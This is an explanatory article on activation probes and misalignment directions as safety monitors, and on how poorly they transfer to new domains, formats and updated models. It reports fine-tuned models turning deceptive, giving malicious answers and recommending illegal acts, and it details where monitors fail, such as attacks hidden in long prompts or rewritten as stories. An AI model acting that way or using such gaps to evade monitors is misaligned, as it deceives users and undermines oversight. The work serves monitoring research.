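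Format also affects how much misalignment the training causes. When Li and colleagues changed the format of a dataset and tried to keep its content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They report drops both from turning advice into code and from turning code into advice, so the effect isn't simply due to code causing less misalignment than advice. The rewriting may have made some of the harmful content less clear.

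Li and colleagues attribute these results to how close each question is to the training data. They took the average hidden state of the training questions in the original model and measured each test question's distance from it. After fine-tuning, closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that hidden states from before the harmful training could predict alignment scores after it. A model trained on bad medical advice may therefore look broadly misaligned on open-ended requests for advice but behave better on a translation task.

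On this basis, Li and colleagues reject the idea that these models switch to an evil persona. When they instructed ordinary models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08. But it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in a Gemma model, so the average is weak evidence about how personas behave in general. A persona feature could also become more active on questions that resemble the training data, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

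Directions are even harder to transfer between different base models. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four small models on insecure code and counted how often they inserted code into answers to 115 non-coding questions. Subtracting a model's own direction removed 21 to 51 such answers. Some directions mapped from another model removed up to 46, but random directions did about as well. The study measured misplaced code rather than harmful advice, so it covers only a small part of emergent misalignment.

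The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 and 0.001 for the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's score may be so low because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. Despite its low average, Gemma became much more deceptive, scoring 0.425 for deception.

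Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions researchers usually ask, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28. A single direction might track how misaligned a model has become without showing whether the model now invents facts, flatters users or discriminates against them.

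### Persona vectors and wrong training data

OpenAI's team found their feature by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, instead started from named traits, mainly evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They prompted a model to show a trait or its opposite and took the difference between the mean activations. Hallucination is the trait closest to professional error. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines it as making up facts or details to seem knowledgeable when uncertain.

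Persona vectors can also screen data before training. For a vector v of length one, researchers compare the average reading on wrong answers with the average on matched correct answers:

shift = mean(h_wrong · v) − mean(h_correct · v)

A positive shift suggests that the wrong answers would push a model towards the trait. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that such shifts can identify training data that will produce a trait.

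The training data need not contain anything openly malicious. Chen and colleagues found that training on invalid solutions to maths problems made models more prone to evil. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives an example from coding, in which a model trained to force file deletion then gave malicious answers to general questions. The paper attributes the change to a shift along the evil vector.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on answers with five levels of error in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the worst. Readings for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the level of error, both in the training data and in the trained models.

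These readings therefore register false answers in several ordinary subjects, but they were less useful for predicting the harm from training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model 12 false facts about current events in two ways. One dataset came from a model instructed to assert the false fact, and the other came from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the persona vectors gave similar readings for both.

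The difference seems to depend on what the model believes. Models became more misaligned when their hidden states still favoured the true fact after training, with a correlation of 0.96 for the instructed version. Emergent misalignment may therefore be more like lying than ignorance. If so, a model that came to believe the wrong dose it was trained on might show little emergent misalignment. Consistent with this view, Herbster and colleagues found that honesty steering reduced misaligned answers in a model trained on risky financial advice.

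### A bad adviser and a single mistake

These studies mainly support the claim that a general direction can detect when a model has learned to give bad advice. Detecting one wrong dose or one misread legal ruling from an ordinary model is a different task, because that model has had no harmful training and no instructions to be wrong.

A direction that separates whole datasets well can still classify single answers poorly. Suppose its readings are normally distributed within each group, and the average for wrong answers is 0.3 standard deviations higher than the average for right ones. The AUROC for single answers is then only 0.58. If researchers instead compare averages over 100 independent answers from the same group, the standard deviation shrinks tenfold and the AUROC rises to 0.98.

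In one test, Wang and colleagues classified individual examples of advice as correct or incorrect by measuring how adding the toxic persona direction changed the original model's ability to predict each answer. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged answers are wrong as the detector catches more of the wrong ones, was 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000. Random guessing would score the share of answers that are wrong, which would be about 0.67 if the test included equal numbers of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

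This result comes closest to a general detector of wrong professional advice, since the data covered health, law and six other fields. But GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers on request, and many were obviously wrong, so they are a poor substitute for the errors a model makes when asked for correct answers.

Natural errors gave a much weaker signal. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect maths answers written by people and on vulnerable functions from real software projects. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, and misalignment was below 1 per cent after the team excluded models that had become too incoherent. They selected earlier checkpoints of some models to avoid incoherence, so shorter training may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests the feature responds more to deliberately bad advice than to ordinary mistakes.

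Steering experiments suggest the same conclusion. Turning up the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. Turning up a different feature, associated with sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. Neither result shows that an ordinary model's mistakes come from these features, because adding a direction can produce a behaviour that usually has another cause.

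A direct test would collect an unmodified model's right and wrong answers to the same medical or legal questions and compare their readings along a misalignment direction fitted elsewhere. None of these studies ran this test. The hospital could reasonably use such a direction to check whether fine-tuning had damaged its assistant, but it has no comparable evidence that the direction would detect a wrong dose.

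## What limited transfer means for reusable safety tools

Suppose the hospital installs its trivia probe anyway. Its assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, of which 200 are wrong. On trivia, the probe catches 80 per cent of wrong answers and flags 5 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, doctors who check every flagged answer would find 160 errors and read 490 correct answers. If the probe catches only 40 per cent of wrong answers on medical questions and flags 20 per cent of correct ones, they would find 80 errors and read 1,960 correct answers. The share of flagged answers that are wrong would fall from about one in four to about one in 25.

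Most alarms are false even at the better rates, because errors are rare. If 20 of the 10,000 answers were wrong, the same probe would raise 16 justified alarms and 499 false ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would raise 16 justified alarms for every false one, so the benchmark would not show this problem.

The best probe in *Grounding Probes* had an F₁ of 0.763 on a test set where 35 per cent of responses contained an unsupported statement. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, where about 10 per cent contained one, F₁ fell to 0.40 at the same threshold. The probe also ranked these two models' responses somewhat less accurately, so the lower error rate explains only part of the fall.

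### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, flagging 80 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones implies an AUROC of 0.96. If medical text raised every score by one standard deviation, the AUROC would still be 0.96, but the old threshold would flag 26 per cent of right answers, or about 2,540 of them.

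AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor uses one, usually where false alarms are rare. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that combined a probe with information from the text. Their AUROCs were 0.957 for recognising high-stakes requests and 0.935 for predicting refusals. With thresholds set to keep the false-alarm rate below 5 per cent, they caught 64 per cent of high-stakes requests and 72 per cent of refusals. The actual false-alarm rates were only 0.7 and 2.4 per cent, so the monitors missed some cases because the thresholds were set cautiously to stay within the limit.

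A harder test concerned whether an agent would obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at the 5 per cent setting it caught none of the 38 tasks in which an attempt went wrong. Other monitors were set to allow a 10 per cent false-alarm rate but raised false alarms on 19 to 20 per cent of tasks. Gao calculated that sampling error alone would produce a gap that large less than 0.2 per cent of the time, so the test tasks must have differed from those used to set the threshold.

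Gao counted an alarm on any of ten attempts as an alarm on the task, which matters a great deal. If a probe raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of replies, independently, the chance of at least one in a ten-reply conversation without errors is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

A hospital that reviews whole conversations would therefore get far more false alarms than the rate per reply suggests.

### Options for a new domain

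| Option | Labels needed from the new domain | Added running cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the threshold | Dozens of right answers, plus wrong ones to measure detection | None | Leaves the ranking as it was |
| Refit the probe | Right and wrong answers, from dozens to thousands | Almost none | Wrong answers are rare and costly to find |
| Train on many domains | None, if the new domain resembles the old ones | Almost none | Unreliable on unfamiliar tasks |
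| Route between specialised probes | Enough to fit a probe for each domain | A small classifier | No suitable probe for a new domain |
| Combine with output confidence | Some, to set the weights | Almost none | Both signals can miss confident mistakes |
| Conformal prediction | Wrong answers, to set the threshold | None | Rejects many right answers |

Recalibration is the easiest repair. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate stays below 5 per cent, a team can set the threshold at the highest score among m error-free cases. This fails only if all m cases score below the true 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. That probability drops below 0.05 at m = 59. A 1 per cent limit requires 299 cases. In a test on web agents, Gao had only 23 error-free cases, too few even for a 10 per cent limit, which requires 29.

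Measuring error detection requires wrong answers, which are harder to collect than right ones. If 2 per cent of answers were wrong, doctors would have to review about 50 to find each error.

A new threshold also can't fix a poor ranking. Under the same normal assumption, a detection rate of 40 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent imply an AUROC of 0.66. Bringing the false-alarm rate back to 5 per cent would cut detection to about 15 per cent, so the doctors would find 29 errors among 519 alarms.

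Refitting can repair the ranking. Beaglehole and colleagues report that their method can learn a concept from as few as 64 labelled prompts. If half of those had to be wrong medical answers, doctors would have to review about 1,600 answers to find the 32 wrong ones. The 64 is a minimum across many concepts, and the same team used more than 10,000 training examples for hallucinations in HaluEval. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* measured how many examples a probe needs to reach half of its eventual improvement. The concept and the test set together explained 42 to 45 per cent of the variation in that number, so the number needed in one domain is a poor guide to the number needed in another.

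The format of the examples can matter more than their number. In *Grounding Probes*, probes trained on 15,090 labelled responses in the intended format outperformed probes trained on much larger question-answering datasets, one with 428,619 examples, by at least 0.16 AUROC. The probes also differed in other ways, and removing the largest of those differences narrowed the advantage to between 0.08 and 0.21.

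Labeled text from one model can at least be reused to train a probe for another. Obeso and colleagues trained a hallucination probe for a Mistral model on annotated text from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own text.

Training on more than 40 datasets helped on new tasks, but a team could count on that help only when the mixture included relevant kinds of question. Routing has the same limit. Hidden states cluster by task in Azizian and colleagues' data, so a router should easily recognise a medical question, but it still needs a medical probe to send the question to.

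Routing also makes the threshold harder to set, because detectors can use different scales. *Grounding Probes* sent only a text-based detector's uncertain cases to a hidden-state probe. AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.03, but the best achievable F₁ fell by 0.03 to 0.04. Averaging the two scores for every response worked better, with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.864 for the text detector alone and 0.894 for the probe alone.

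Output confidence is an obvious signal to combine with a probe, but the probe may then add little. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, predicted whether a user's hint had changed a model's moral judgement. The difference between the logits of the two possible answers scored 0.92 to 0.96 in four models, while monitors trained on the full internal record scored 0.96 to 0.98. A hospital should therefore measure how much a probe improves on confidence alone before paying for medical labels.

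### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that limits how often one kind of error occurs. Azizian and colleagues used it to limit the share of wrong answers that a system accepts as right to α = 0.3. The standard version works as follows:

1. Fit a probe that gives higher scores to answers more likely to be right.
2. Score n wrong answers that the probe has not seen.
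3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold τ at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Accept a new answer only if it scores above τ.

With nine wrong answers, τ is the seventh-lowest score. A tenth wrong answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the new order, and three of those are above τ. The system therefore has a 30 per cent chance of accepting it.

This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new wrong answer with any of the calibration answers wouldn't change the probabilities. The limit would hold even if the probe's scores were random, but the system would then accept only 30 per cent of right answers. The guarantee holds only on average, so the system may accept wrong answers at a higher rate for a particular kind of question.

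Azizian and colleagues tested it on tasks that were not in the probe's training data, where exchangeability fails. They also tried a multi-task version, which searches for a threshold that should hold on most new tasks.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
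| Multi-task conformal prediction | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the limit on average, but in a fifth of the tests it accepted 47 per cent or more of the wrong answers. The multi-task method was safer but rejected far more right answers. At its average rates, the hospital's assistant would deliver 2,352 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and pass the other 7,630 to a doctor. The error rate among delivered answers would fall from 2 to 0.8 per cent.

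Even the multi-task guarantee wouldn't strictly cover medicine, because it assumes a new task comes from the same population as the earlier ones. To get enough tasks, the team randomly split its datasets into pieces of 1,000 examples, and two pieces of a trivia dataset resemble each other much more than either resembles a triage case.

### Probes in deployed models

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described probes for monitoring their public models. These probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons rather than wrong answers, but their inputs change in the same ways.

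*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the research behind Google's probes. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash using short prompts and conversations, then tested them on cyberattack requests hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table gives percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
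|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention-trained probe, highest token scores | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 44.0 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the harmful request. If 100 tokens score +10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −1. Using the highest scores avoids this, but a long prompt has many more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. Averaging over ten tokens was a good compromise. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

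The ten-token probe still missed 42 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts but 6.7 per cent of harmless cybersecurity questions, so an overall false-alarm rate would understate how often security professionals are wrongly flagged. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using the probe for clear cases and sending the rest, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

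Anthropic's system has a similar structure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports running it in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. A linear probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. In a separate analysis, a similar probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so here too, false alarms were more common near the subject the probe monitored.

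Neither company reports results by language. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect hidden instructions in one language, Chinese or English, and the probes transferred well to the other. Transfer from Chinese to English was steadier across layers than transfer from English to Chinese.

A monitor can also become less accurate when the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) kept probes fixed while updating two open models. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1 to 3 per cent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent. Performance fell most for probes that detect private information and least for probes that detect refusal. The updates affected thresholds more than rankings. The median AUROC for detecting high-stakes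 requests fell by only 0.014, but the share caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. Realigning the new activations without labels repaired all 111 failures that Duan tried to fix.

Small numerical changes seem mostly harmless. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) changed batch size and precision and found that accuracy on prompts never moved by more than half a percentage point. However, *Grounding Probes* reports that accidentally mixing precisions during development lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16, so an operator should still check the effect of such changes.

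### Reading one model's answers with another

A hospital that rents a closed model can't read the model's hidden states, but it could pass each finished response to an open model, called an observer, and apply a probe to that model. In *Grounding Probes*, the observer reads the source documents, the question and the response, and the probe averages one middle layer's hidden states over the response.

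With four observers, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 on responses from six models. Leaving one of the six models out of training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. When the team asked the same observers directly whether a response was unsupported, the AUROC was at least 0.166 lower, though it tried only one prompt.

Observers can also help locate errors. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that even a smaller observer could match or beat the writing model's own hidden states at marking where a hallucination begins. One of their test sets contained only 57 such starting points, so the result needs to be tested on more examples.

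Oldfield and colleagues measured more directly what the original hidden states add. They fed each exchange back to the same model in a different wording or layout and trained monitors on the new hidden states. The original hidden states improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of these versions. The improvement was larger when rewording the prompt changed the model's behaviour.

An observer can be used with a new generator without a new probe, but it still has to be tested on new subject areas. *Grounding Probes* makes no claim about medicine, law or finance. An observer also has no access to what the generator believed, so it is a poor choice for detecting lies about specialist knowledge.

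### A minimum transfer test

A company that sells a probe as general should publish at least these results:

1. **Held-out domains.** Keep whole domains out of training and out of the choice of layer and threshold, and report each one separately. One of Gao's text-based monitors had a false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent overall and 14.3 per cent on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.
2. **Matched formats.** Change the subject while keeping the format, then change the format while keeping the subject. Otherwise a shared multiple-choice layout can look like a shared error signal.
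3. **Simple baselines.** Compare the probe with answer length, word counts and the model's confidence. In *Grounding Probes*, length alone scored 0.664. Comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's score from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained little of its success.
4. **Random directions.** Run the same detection and steering tests with many random vectors, since some of these score well above chance.
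5. **Ranking within a question.** Score right and wrong answers to the same question, so that a probe for difficulty can't pass as a probe for errors.
6. **A fixed threshold.** Set it in advance, then report errors caught and false alarms at the error rate expected in use.
7. **Separate results for detection and correction.** For correction, count the right answers that steering breaks as well as the wrong ones it repairs, since the two nearly cancelled out in Liu's medical tests.

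The company should repeat the test after each fine-tuning. If it also sells the probe for use with other models, it should test the probe with the model and the data changed together, as *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) does. No published study of medical or legal errors seems to report all seven results.

### A weak detector as a first filter

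A probe that fails this test may still be worth running because it takes so little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many. A false alarm also does less harm when it triggers a second automatic check instead of a refusal or a call to a doctor.

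A first filter has to catch nearly all errors, though, because the second check covers only the answers the filter flags. Suppose the hospital wants its filter to flag 90 per cent of wrong answers. Under the earlier normal assumption, the probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would send about 1,300 of the 10,000 answers to the second check, and the one with an AUROC of 0.66 would send about 7,600. Random selection would have to send 9,000 to catch the same share of errors, so the weaker probe reduces the second check's workload only slightly.

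The recalibrated weak probe looks better when review time is fixed. If doctors can read only about 520 answers a month, the ones it flags would include 29 errors, compared with about 10 in a random sample. That is a real gain for almost no money, provided that selecting answers by the model's own confidence wouldn't find as many. The other 171 errors would still reach patients, so the hospital couldn't assume that an answer is safe because the probe didn't flag it.
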